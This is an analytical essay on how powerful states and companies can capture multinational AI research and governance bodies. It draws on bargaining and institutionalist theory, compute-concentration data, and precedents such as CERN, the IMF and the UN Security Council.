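# Capture and unequal influence in multinational bodies for AI development and governance

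## What capture and unequal influence mean, and the kinds of shared body

A multinational AI body is an organisation through which several states together build, study or oversee advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers and politicians have proposed such bodies for years, and governments began to set some up in 2025 and 2026. A small state invited to join will pay a subscription, send delegates and perhaps accept limits on what its own companies may do, so it needs some idea of whether the body's decisions will take any account of its interests.

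Whether a seat with little influence is worth having depends on the alternative. There might be no shared body, leaving the state to buy AI services from foreign companies on their terms. One powerful state might run a body alone and grant others access as a favour. Or several small states might form their own coalition. A seat with little influence can be better than having no shared body but worse than joining a coalition of equals.

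In bargaining theory, a participant's *outside option* is what it would get if it stayed out or left. Outside options differ greatly among states that would join the same body. The leading state, meaning the member with the most advanced technology and the best outside option, could carry on alone. A smaller participant could not build the technology by itself, and the body's work would continue if it left.

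### Capture and unequal influence

*Unequal influence* means that some participants shape decisions more than others do. Members may agree to this openly, for instance by giving more votes to those who pay more. *Capture* is narrower and means that a body's decisions repeatedly turn away from its stated purpose and towards the interest of one member, group or industry. Either can happen through *formal power*, which is influence written into the rules as votes, seats and vetoes, or through *informal influence*, which works outside those rules through money, staff, information, private pressure or the threat to leave.

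Suppose ten states set up a centre to test frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) for dangerous abilities. One state pays 40% of the budget, and the treaty gives it 40% of the votes. With two allies, it outvotes the other seven and places the centre in its own capital. This is unequal influence rather than capture, because every member agreed to the distribution of votes and the centre still tests models.

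Suppose the centre's scientists propose, three years in a row, to test the models of that state's largest company. Each year the state's delegate tells the director in private that the next payment may be late, and each year the director takes the company off the testing list. Although nobody casts a vote or breaks a rule, the state has captured the centre on the one matter where its interest conflicts with the centre's purpose.

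The definition requires repetition because every director trims a work plan, so a single dropped test would prove little. It also judges capture against the body's stated purpose. If the founding treaty had exempted the paying state's companies from testing from the start, the exemption would not count as capture. But a smaller participant would have as much reason to worry about that treaty as about the private remarks.

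Informal capture is also hard to prove. An outsider who sees only the list of tested companies can't tell whether one was left out because of a threat or because the scientists honestly thought other models were riskier. Voting records don't help when the pressure works before anyone calls a vote.

Writers on new scientific institutions tend to use the word "capture" only for companies. CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world* warns of "potential capture by multinational enterprises", and Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, raises the same concern about large technology firms in an AI laboratory. The invented example shows that a government can also capture an institution, sometimes on a company's behalf.

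### Six channels of influence

A member or a company can bend a shared body's decisions in at least six ways.

- *Votes and seats.* The rules may give a member extra votes, a lasting place on the governing board or a veto. A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to how often those votes change a result.
- *Money.* A body that draws much of its budget from one contributor has reason to avoid offending it, whatever the voting rules. The contributor can also tie its payment to the work it favours, or pay in equipment that its own firms build.
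- *Staff and leadership.* The secretariat, meaning the permanent staff and their head, usually drafts the papers on which delegates decide. A member whose nationals fill the senior posts, or which lends experts free of charge, can shape a proposal before other delegates read it.
- *Location.* The host state gains jobs and contracts. Unless the treaty grants immunities, its visa officers and export-control officials also decide who may enter the building and what may leave it.
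- *Information and technology.* Members and companies that own the most advanced systems know things about them that the body can learn only if the owners tell it. They can also withhold the equipment or the models on which its work depends.
- *The threat to leave.* A member with a good outside option can win concessions by hinting that it may go. The threat may never appear in the minutes, and it works best when the member never has to carry it out.

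The technology channel is unusually strong in AI, partly because whoever controls the supply of chips can shut out a particular user. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that chips are physical objects, and that large AI developers need thousands of them in conspicuous data centres that use a lot of power. A few firms also dominate several steps in designing and making chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to withhold once they are out because they are easy to copy.

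A government can also cut off access to a finished model while it still runs on its maker's servers. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a conversation with the former White House official Chris McGuire, recounts how the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter in June 2026 that restricted foreign access to its new model, Claude Fable 5. The model, which had gone live on a Tuesday, was offline by Friday.

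### Five kinds of shared body

What a captor can gain depends on what the body does. A *joint laboratory* runs research facilities that its members share, so a captor could gain the site, the construction contracts, the scientific posts and control over the choice of experiments. Twelve states founded CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. It gives its members accelerators that none of them could afford alone. Chatham House counted 23 members, each with one vote, and Estonia and Slovenia have joined since. The members of ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, hope to show that nuclear fusion can work as a source of energy. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed its founding agreement in 2006.

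In a *joint AI project*, several states together build advanced AI systems. States would want influence over the project mainly to decide who may use the model, for what, and who holds its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it). The project has no close precedent, but Intelsat comes nearest in one respect, because its members pooled their money to operate a working technology and sell its services. Intelsat began in 1964, with the United States as its leading member, to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. It had more than 140 member states by the time it transferred its satellites to a private company in 2001.

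An *inspection agency* checks whether states or companies keep to agreed limits. Capture would show in whom it inspects, who sees the confidential information its inspectors collect, and whether it declares a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 and has about 180 member states, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

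A *scientific panel* assesses evidence for governments. The usual template is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the United Nations created a panel for AI in 2025. Such a panel owns no reactor or AI model, so a state or an industry has less to take from it. Either can still gain a say in who writes the assessment, which risks it covers and how firmly the summary describes them.

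A *standards body* writes technical rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. Its rules can make one company's existing practice mandatory for everyone and force competitors to rebuild their products. Whoever can afford to send engineers to every drafting meeting has much of the influence.

Proposals for AI often call for more than one kind of shared body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats an inspection agency, a non-proliferation treaty and a US-led allied partnership as distinct institutions. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* looks for separate lessons in CERN and the IPCC, although it covers only research into AI's risks.

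### What "CERN for AI" refers to

The phrase "CERN for AI" is used for more than one of these kinds of body. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found many overlapping and competing descriptions of what such a body would do, and sorted them into five concepts.

Proposals for a shared body differ widely. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a merger of frontier AI efforts into a single, highly secure project. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* describes computing infrastructure with which Europe could build its own frontier models. The same think tank's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, focuses on a research institution that gives leading scientists money and autonomy to make AI trustworthy. Some of the advocates Chatham House describes want a laboratory for safety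 research that would build no AI systems of its own.

Others use the comparison for a group of countries that excludes the superpowers. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), uses the phrase for joint research among "middle powers" such as the EU, Britain, Canada, India and Japan. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for a similar partnership.

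Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* objects to the EU's use of CERN's name. CERN's founders bound themselves by treaty to build something together, and the article argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of that.

A smaller participant can learn almost nothing from the label about what membership would give it. In Brundage's version, members would have a stake in what might be the strongest model in existence and would compete for control of it. In the safety-laboratory version, the body would probably not own the most capable systems and, as Chatham House points out, would depend on commercial developers for information about them. A member could have a fair share of the votes and still learn only what the companies chose to disclose.

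### How concentrated AI capacity is

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The estimate, dated October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, draws on customs records.

Similarly, an older count by Epoch AI, from May 2025, put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in the cluster data as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque.

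Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these were equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, or roughly a third of China's total, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The US government therefore does not itself own most of the computing power behind the country's lead, and a joint AI project would have to reach agreement with a few companies as well as with Washington.

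A machine's location also doesn't determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of these systems remotely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's computing supply in November 2026 came from machines that Chinese firms rented remotely.

That month the US government issued a rule on such rentals. Suppliers now need a US licence to ship chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. They also need one to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Even so, if Malaysia's government counts the data centres in the country as an outside option, it has to take US licensing into account.

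Frontier model development is similarly concentrated. According to ECFR's commentary, the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. The gap looks even wider when measured by the computing power used in training. Poleg, using Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026, finds that the two countries account for nearly all of that computing power, though the calculation covers only models for which Epoch has an estimate.

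Smaller states do hold positions elsewhere in the supply chain, some of them important. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 positions. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but only one is located in the country. Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing, and its own companies are linked to one.

The Netherlands is a stronger case. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so the country's leaving might harm a joint AI project more than its share of the budget would suggest. That depends on whether the Dutch government can direct what ASML sells, and Liu and Turobov caution that a government does not necessarily control a company that has its headquarters or a factory in the country.

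## The case that shared governance protects smaller members

In the hopeful view of shared AI bodies, a leading state wants the other members' consent, money, talent or supplies, and they provide these only if the leader accepts rules that limit what it can do to them. The Netherlands, for example, has 18 million people, but its monopoly on advanced lithography machines gives it something Washington wants. On this view, the rules outlast the bargain, so smaller members keep some protection even after the leader needs them less.

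Most of the theory comes from two American political scientists who were not writing about AI. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asked why a dominant state would agree to limit its own power. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) asked why international rules survive after the state that sponsored them loses its dominance.

### Why a strong state would accept limits

A state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or build institutions with them. In Ikenberry's account, domination commits the winner to endless fights over who gets what. Institutions could preserve for decades an arrangement that suits the winner, but weaker states hesitate to join because they fear the winner will exploit or abandon them. To reassure them, the winner gives up some freedom of action, which Ikenberry calls "strategic restraint", and in return they commit to the order it prefers.

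Shared governance benefits weaker states by limiting the "returns to power", or how much a state can do with a temporary advantage. Similarly, a party that loses an election accepts defeat more easily when the winner can't seize its property or cancel the next vote.

The bargain depends on the partners adding more value than their terms cost the leading state. Suppose that state could earn $100 billion a year from advanced AI alone, and $130 billion with partners who bring engineers, electricity and customers. In return, the partners ask for guaranteed access and a say over safety rules, which cost the leader $20 billion a year. The leader accepts because it still earns $110 billion, which is $10 billion more than it would earn alone.

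Some years later the leader has trained more engineers of its own and could earn $115 billion alone. It would leave if leaving were free. But if replacing one shared agreement with dozens of separate ones would cost it $10 billion a year, it stays. Once it could earn more than $120 billion alone, it leaves or demands new terms. The partners' protection therefore depends on how much they add and how much leaving would cost the leader.

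Ikenberry tests his argument on the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The United States went furthest after 1945, when it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods monetary institutions and the NATO alliance. It was so much stronger than the European states that they badly wanted guarantees, and it could give up quick gains for lasting ones. The main parties were also democracies, whose open politics made their promises easier to believe. A general security guarantee proposed in 1815 failed chiefly because the states involved, including Tsar Alexander's Russia, could not make binding commitments. On this reasoning, other states should find a promise of restraint from Washington more credible than one from Beijing.

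It is less clear how tightly the postwar institutions bound the United States. Ikenberry concedes that Washington tried to lock others in while "leaving itself as unencumbered as possible". Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of restraint but doubts the theory of binding institutions behind it. The Cold War also complicates the evidence, because a common enemy gave the allies a reason to cooperate regardless of the rules. Ikenberry answers that NATO and the other institutions survived the Soviet collapse. Their survival suggests that members still found them useful, but it does not show that they restrained the United States.

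### Why the rules might last

Keohane explains why leaving might be hard. He studies "regimes", the rules, procedures and shared expectations that govern an area such as trade. Regimes are hard to create because governments distrust one another and negotiation takes time. Once a regime exists, officials know their counterparts, information circulates, and each new issue takes less work to settle than it would on its own. A government that dislikes a rule has to weigh that rule against the work of building a replacement, and may decide to put up with it.

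Repeated dealings also discourage cheating. In Keohane's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each score 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. A player who cheats a cooperator scores 4 and leaves the victim with 1. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, a player who cheats gains one point once, then loses one in every later round in which the other refuses to cooperate. A regime has a similar effect by linking issues, so a government that breaks a trade rule on steel may suffer for it in talks about textiles.

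Unlike a leading state and a small one, the two players in this game have equal stakes. If Estonia stopped cooperating with the United States on AI, the United States would lose far less than a point, so the threat of ending cooperation, which keeps equal players honest, would hardly deter it.

The Bretton Woods monetary system is evidence for both sides. Keohane notes that for some years the US government followed monetary rules that restricted its freedom of action. On 15 August 1971 it broke them unilaterally. Smaller members had years of predictable American behaviour but could not prevent its end.

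Keohane also warns against inferring too much from weak states' decisions to join. A state joins when it expects to do at least as well inside as outside, but a strong state can first make staying out worse. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and increased its control over Middle Eastern oil. Both gave Britain more to lose by resisting American plans for world trade and money. Some of the British who agreed to the terms thought them a lamentable necessity. A government that signs an AI treaty because it fears losing its supply of chips would be in much the same position.

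### How advocates apply the argument to AI

Brundage begins his case for a civilian "CERN for AI" with the risk that superhuman AI could harm everyone. He argues that everyone therefore deserves a share of its benefits as compensation, and that no single company or government should develop it for its own ends. A leading state could agree with this and still do nothing, so he adds practical reasons. The best security engineers and safety researchers now work for competing projects, and a merged project could use them all. With a long lead over everyone else, it could also slow down when safety required it.

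Smaller countries would gain access to advanced systems and a chance to shape them. They might also face less danger from other states' military AI, which Brundage expects to make up a smaller share of the world's total.

Brundage wants to concentrate the technology while spreading out control of it, and he compares this to electricity, where governments require monopoly suppliers to serve everyone. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a government can enforce its rules on an electricity company, but nobody can do the same to the United States.

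Brundage relies partly on security engineering instead. In his design, nobody could remove the model's weights from the data centre without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. This barrier could stop a host government as well as a thief. But he also suggests that the US National Security Agency might test the defences, which would show one member's spies the weak points. He acknowledges the danger of "capture by the national security state" but sees no better way to make the project secure. He also considers distrust between the United States and China a legitimate reason for scepticism.

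*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) examines countries with little AI capacity, which it calls the "Global AI Majority" and places mostly in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. The obstacles it discusses include scarce computing power, training data centred on English and unevenly distributed talent. States at the frontier also restrict AI because it has both military and civilian uses.

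Adan and colleagues propose aligning the interests of the two groups, building participation into the design of institutions, and providing assurance that wider access will be safe. The last proposal fits the bargaining argument well. In the invented example, safety assurance would reduce the $20 billion that the partners' demands cost the leader, because sharing a model is less risky when recipients can show they will prevent its misuse.

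António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the broadest claim. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was speaking at the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative with 29 founding members. Guterres argued that all of humanity must shape a technology that will shape its future. His argument is about legitimacy and doesn't specify what a seat would entitle a country to. A country with no meaningful vote, no access to models and no staff able to follow the technical papers would be about as exposed as it would be with no shared body at all.

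### Four protections and what they require

A vote protects a member when it can change the result and the body decides something the member cares about. A veto is stronger because it lets one state block a harmful change alone, but it can't force the body to do anything useful. A veto can also be abused. Brundage worries that a country with a secret AI project could use its voting power to slow the shared one and give itself time to catch up. He would require wider approval for high-stakes decisions and have randomly chosen people make some of them.

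Votes and vetoes don't protect smaller members if the leading member can make the decision outside the body. Suppose a treaty lets Portugal block the release of a dangerous model but leaves an American company free to release an equivalent one. Portugal would then be little safer than if the United States ran the body alone.

A treaty can give smaller members a legal right to AI access that would otherwise be a favour. The treaty has to specify which model members may use, how much computing time they get and how soon, or the leading member can comply by providing last year's system. Brundage's plan includes limited use of the most capable AI and freer use of weaker versions, and a country's industry might fare very differently under each.

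The right of access also has to hold during a dispute. If all the servers are in one state, and its government can order the operator to cut off foreigners, as Washington did with Claude Fable 5, other members depend on that government's goodwill much as they would without a treaty. Brundage also suggests placing some models, perhaps weaker ones, in secure data centres around the world. A government would find it harder to cut off access to a model running in another country.

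Keohane uses an example from the economist George Akerlof to explain why governments refuse deals with better-informed partners. A buyer who can't tell a sound used car from a bad one offers less or walks away, so some sales that would have suited both sides never happen. An international secretariat can help with this problem by giving all members unbiased information on roughly equal terms. A small state could then judge an AI model without paying for its own testing laboratory.

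The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers, released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, defends it as the start of a common evidence base and points to CERN and the UN's aviation agency as models. She also observes that policymakers lack verified measurements of AI systems. A panel can't supply those by reviewing published research. Verified measurements require access to models whose owners would rather not show them, and staff who can report the results without fearing the owners' government. Members also need a few experts of their own to use what they receive. Even so, because a published assessment can't be taken back, it leaves a small state better informed than it would be without a shared body.

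Members can bargain as a group by pooling what they could withhold, as European governments did when they negotiated with the United States over satellites. Adan and colleagues recommend stronger regional bodies for this reason. Group bargaining works only if the members want similar things and together hold something the leader can't easily replace.

Smaller states must also resist separate offers from the leading state. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, recounts that Singapore received a free trade agreement after supporting the Bush administration's war on terrorism. The same administration sought separate deals with dozens of countries to get around the International Criminal Court. Smaller states could form a coalition without joining any body that includes the leading state. A shared body adds most when it puts several issues on one agenda, because a government can then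 give way on one issue in exchange for help on another, as Keohane explains.

### What the leading states need from others

Except for published information, these protections last only while the leader would lose something by ignoring them. Ikenberry's comparison of Europe with East Asia illustrates this. After 1945 the United States wanted a great deal from Europe, including German integration and a barrier against communism, and could not get it by force. It therefore accepted multilateral rules, although "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal". In East Asia it was dominant and wanted less, so it made separate security agreements that left it freer. The regions also differed in other ways. Europe, for example, had several states of similar size that could form a single alliance.

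The smaller participants' strongest AI assets are in chip manufacturing. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using ASML's lithography machines. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of the fast memory these chips need. The United States could not quickly replace any of these suppliers.

The Netherlands and Taiwan also depend on the United States. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources built in California, TSMC earns much of its revenue from American customers, and Taiwan relies on American support for its defence. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which will gradually reduce the American need for factories in Taiwan.

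China needs the same suppliers even more, because its own chipmakers are behind. But the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments are close to Washington and can't freely trade these supplies for influence in a Chinese-led body. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government held back the licence ASML needed to ship its most advanced machine to China. Washington got what it wanted without giving the Dutch a vote over American AI policy. This outcome resembles Ikenberry's East Asian pattern more than his European one, even though the Netherlands had a supplier that no one could replace.

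Talent is harder for a government to use as leverage. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, particularly from China and India, but these researchers choose their own employers. A small state can train researchers and pay them to stay, but this takes years. China trains a large domestic workforce and depends less on immigration. If AI systems take over more research work, the United States and China will both need foreign researchers less.

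Countries that can supply electricity have some influence while power for data centres is scarce. Canada and Norway have hydropower, and the Gulf states can offer energy, land and capital together. Any of them could speed up an American project, but none could stop one, because the United States has large energy supplies of its own and can choose among several hosts. China can build power stations quickly at home and needs foreign electricity even less.

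Companies in both countries want foreign customers to help pay for expensive models. The EU, with about 450 million people, can attach conditions to sales that a company would be reluctant to refuse. Uruguay can't do this alone, but it might be able to as part of a large Latin American group.

A country such as Malawi has no advanced chip industry, little spare electricity and few customers able to pay for AI. Keohane noted that research partnerships attract weak states "with much to gain" and little to contribute. These partnerships fail if the strong states stay away.

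Malawi can still bargain with its consent. Ikenberry argues that weaker states can resist and undermine a dominant power's policies, and that multilateral rules help to win their cooperation. He also points out that they lose bargaining power when there is no rival camp to join. Competition between the United States and China restores some of that power. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, which suggests that China wants support from countries like Malawi. But another government's signature could easily replace Malawi's, so Malawi probably can't get much in return.

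How much the leader will concede to win consent also depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. Ikenberry reasons that a dominant state that foresees its own decline should want rules that will still protect it when others are stronger. Only officials who expect their dominance to last forever have reason to loosen their commitments. American officials who think their lead in AI is temporary might therefore accept limits now. Those who believe the first country to build far more capable AI will stay ahead permanently would see little to gain from such limits.

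## The case that shared bodies serve their strongest members

The hopeful view assumes that a leading state needs other members enough to accept limits, and that states join a body because they expect to gain from it. Three political scientists dispute parts of this. Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), doubts that institutions restrain powerful states at all. Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), argues that a state can freely join a body that leaves it worse off than before the body existed. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), accepts that written rules govern most of a body's work but argues that the leading state bypasses them when something important is at stake.

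### Institutions as a mirror of power

Mearsheimer is a realist, meaning he explains world politics mainly by the competition for power. No authority stands above states, each can hurt the others, and none can be certain what another intends. A state therefore worries about its rivals' gains from an agreement as well as its own.

Suppose a joint laboratory would add $20 billion a year to the value of American AI and $30 billion to the value of Chinese AI. The US government would sign if it counted only its own gain, but it might refuse if it expected to face China in a military crisis, because the agreement would shrink its lead by $10 billion a year. The possibility of cheating also makes agreement harder. Military technology can change the balance of power quickly, so a partner that secretly broke a limit might gain a decisive advantage before anyone found out.

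This reasoning applies less to small allies. Estonia would not become a rival to the United States however much it gained from a shared laboratory, so Washington could be generous, at least until it feared that models were leaking to China through Estonia.

Mearsheimer agrees that states cooperate, and that even rivals signed arms-control agreements during the Cold War. But he argues that such deals roughly reflect the distribution of power, and that the strongest states design institutions to keep or increase their share of it. He calls NATO "essentially an American tool for managing power". On his account, the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace in Europe, and NATO reflected that balance. By the same reasoning, votes in an AI body would follow the distribution of chips and models. The United States would either refuse to give Portugal a veto over American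 models or ignore the veto when it mattered.

NATO's later history poses a problem for this argument. Mearsheimer wrote that, with the Soviet Union gone, the alliance would have to disappear or rebuild itself around a new distribution of power. NATO has since grown from 16 members to 32. A realist can describe the expansion as rebuilding around American dominance, but Mearsheimer's prediction is hard to disprove because it would also have fit NATO's collapse.

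In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) ask why governments would keep expanding institutions that had no significance. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and prefer a more congenial theory. Keohane and Martin find such a collective delusion hard to believe because realist ideas are so influential in policy debates. Ruggie (1995) adds that the American officials who built the postwar institutions had to overcome realist opposition.

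These are good replies to the claim that institutions hardly matter, but they don't show that the rules restrain the leading state. A case where the leading state lost a decision it cared about and complied would be better evidence of protection.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers evidence for both sides. In December 2003 the United States withdrew tariffs on imported steel after smaller members won a WTO case against it, although the EU's threat to retaliate against American goods probably helped. The United States later blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body. Smaller members could not keep the body running without American consent, and by December 2019 it had too few judges to hear cases.

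### Why a state may join and still lose

Gruber criticises the common assumption that institutions arise because they benefit all their members. In his account, a leading state that can go ahead without the others doesn't have to threaten them to make them join on bad terms, because going ahead changes what they get by staying out.

Suppose a small state has an AI industry worth 10 units a year. The leading state and two allies then set up a joint AI project. Engineers move to the project, chipmakers serve it first and customers prefer its models. If the small state stays out, its industry shrinks to 6. If it joins, it can use the project's models but has to follow the project's rules and buy from its suppliers, which leaves it with 8.

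| Situation | What the small state gets |
|---|---|
| No shared body exists | 10 |
| The body exists and the state stays out | 6 |
| The body exists and the state joins | 8 |

The government joins because membership is worth 8 to it and staying out is worth 6. It is still worse off than before the project began, when its position was worth 10, but it could not keep that position once the others had gone ahead. Nobody forced it to sign, its parliament may have approved the treaty by a large majority, and its ministers can truthfully call membership the best choice available.

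Voluntary membership therefore proves only that joining was better than staying out. A long list of members doesn't add much, since every small state could make the same calculation about a body that harmed all of them. A better test is whether members would abolish the body if they could. The small state in the example would never leave alone, but it would vote to dissolve the project and return to 10. It would also help to know whether the state had asked for the project or lobbied against it before the founders began.

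In Keohane's example of postwar Britain, the United States applied pressure deliberately. Gruber argues that the founders may harm outsiders without such pressure, merely by pursuing their own plans.

Small states could sometimes protect themselves by refusing together. Suppose the leader needs at least three of five small states before it can proceed. If all five refuse, each keeps its 10. But a government that expects three others to join would get 8 inside the body and only 6 outside, so it may join as a precaution. The leader can exploit this fear by offering an extra 3 to each of the first three states that sign. Those three end up with 11, up from 10, and would honestly report that the body had been good for them. The other two must choose between 8 and 6.

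Better rules, such as guaranteed access to the project's models, would still help the two late joiners. But even if such access raised their payoff from 8 to 9, they would be worse off than if the project had never existed.

In real cases, the payoffs have to be inferred. One of Gruber's main examples is the European Monetary System, which from 1979 limited how far its members' currencies could move against one another, and which he argues did not benefit every member. Another is Mexico's decision to join the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. Canada already had a free trade agreement with the United States, so Mexico risked losing investment and sales if it stayed out. But Mexico's government also wanted a treaty that would make its market reforms difficult to reverse. It may therefore have preferred NAFTA to the earlier situation, though a Mexican maize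 farmer might well have had the opposite preference.

Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions but rejects his explanation of why institutions have grown in number and strength.

Gruber's argument is also difficult to apply to AI because the small state might not have kept its 10 even without a joint project. If American companies would have drawn away its engineers and customers anyway, it would have fallen to 6, and membership would make it 2 better off. The project causes the loss only if it speeds up the leader's progress or shuts outsiders out more completely than the leader would have done alone. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and can already do a great deal alone, so 6 may be a more realistic starting point than 10 for a project it leads.

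### Ordinary rules and vital interests

The United States has about 17% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. This is enough to block the few decisions that need 85% of the votes, but far short of the majority needed to approve an ordinary loan. Still, Stone's main observation is that the United States "runs the show" at the IMF, according to *Controlling Institutions*, PONARS Eurasia's report of a talk he gave about his book.

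Stone explains this by distinguishing ordinary decisions from those on which the leading state has intense preferences. Written rules settle ordinary decisions, but when the United States cares intensely, informal procedures allow it to get its way while the rules formally remain in force. At the IMF, the Executive Board, which represents the members, is weak and leaves much to the management. American officials can then deal with the management through a back channel.

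Other members tolerate this because a state with good alternatives to a shared body can't credibly promise to obey a rule that would seriously harm its interests. Stone notes that the United States marginalised the UN Security Council when the Council failed to support its policies in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. In trade, the United States often gets more by negotiating with one country at a time than through the WTO. The other members therefore have to choose between allowing the United States occasional exceptions and having a body that it ignores.

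Suppose an AI agency makes ten decisions a year, and each decision made under the rules is worth 1 point to a small member. The leading state overrides one decision a year, and the small member loses 3 points each time, so membership is worth 9 minus 3, or 6. If the leading state left, the agency would follow its rules every time but would lose access to the best models. Each decision would then be worth only 0.4, for a total of 4, so the small member is better off putting up with the override.

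A second override each year would reduce the value of membership to 2, and the small member would then prefer an agency without the leading state. Stone argues that this limits how often a leader can interfere. The United States uses international organisations partly because they make its policies look legitimate, and it loses that benefit if it interferes too often. Stone writes that the IMF has tilted so far towards American preferences that it has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. He expects that a declining United States would interfere less and that written rules would therefore become more important.

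Informal power can also help a smaller member. Leaders of poor countries sometimes ask Washington to intervene with an international organisation on their behalf, and Washington extracts political concessions in return. A country that Washington has no interest in helping gets the ordinary terms.

The bargain may be worse in AI than the arithmetic suggests, because the leading state is unlikely to choose its overrides at random. A small state might join mainly for guaranteed access to advanced models during a crisis. If the nine ordinary decisions concern testing formats and the tenth cuts off its hospitals' access, the state could lose 20 from the override instead of 3. Even if such a crisis came only one year in ten, the state would still need to prepare for it.

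Stone's theory risks fitting any outcome, because one can infer that the United States cared intensely whenever it wins and didn't whenever it loses. Stone reduces this risk by predicting that American influence should appear as exceptions to the usual IMF terms, and only when countries important to the United States urgently need money. He tests these predictions against IMF records of loan conditions and examines five financial crises, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001.

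The Mexican case is ambiguous, because a collapse there could have spread to other countries and an impartial official might also have made an exception. An institutionalist can add that in Stone's own theory the rules hold most of the time. If one state ran the body alone, smaller members would have no comparable rules to rely on.

### Aid, loans and votes

The UN Security Council offers a cleaner test, because a country's value to the great powers rises and falls on known dates. The Council can authorise sanctions and military action. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and can't stand for immediate re-election.

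In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) studied American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. Their data had 5,425 observations, each covering one country in one year. They compared each country with itself at other times to remove the effect of lasting differences such as size or location, and they also accounted for worldwide and regional trends.

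A temporary seat on the UN Security Council was associated with a 59% increase in American aid, or about $16 million a year for a typical developing country. This average is statistically weak, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between 5% and 10% of the time. The evidence is stronger when years are sorted by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Council. Members' aid rose by nearly 170%, or about $45 million, in the third of years with the most mentions, and essentially not at all in the third with the fewest.

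The timing also suggests that donors were paying for votes. Aid began to rise in the year a country won election to the Council, peaked in its second year there and fell almost to its old level afterwards. If membership had simply drawn attention to a country's poverty, donors would probably have stayed interested for longer. If the country had been gaining diplomatic influence anyway, aid should have started to rise before the election.

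The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Kuziemko and Werker leave out country-years with no recorded American aid, the increase in busy years drops to about 40%, though it remains statistically significant. They also can't observe how a country would have voted without the money.

Countries that give more foreign aid are more likely to win election to the Council, according to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), so membership is not random. This is a smaller problem for Kuziemko and Werker than it may seem, because they compare each country with itself and the rules fix when it leaves.

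Dreher, Lang and colleagues come closer to supplying the missing evidence by using records of UN Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015. American allies that voted with the United States received more aid directly from Washington, while less friendly countries that voted the same way received IMF loans. Temporary members that voted against the United States received neither benefit. The payments could still have gone to countries that would have voted that way anyway, but they are hard to explain by need alone.

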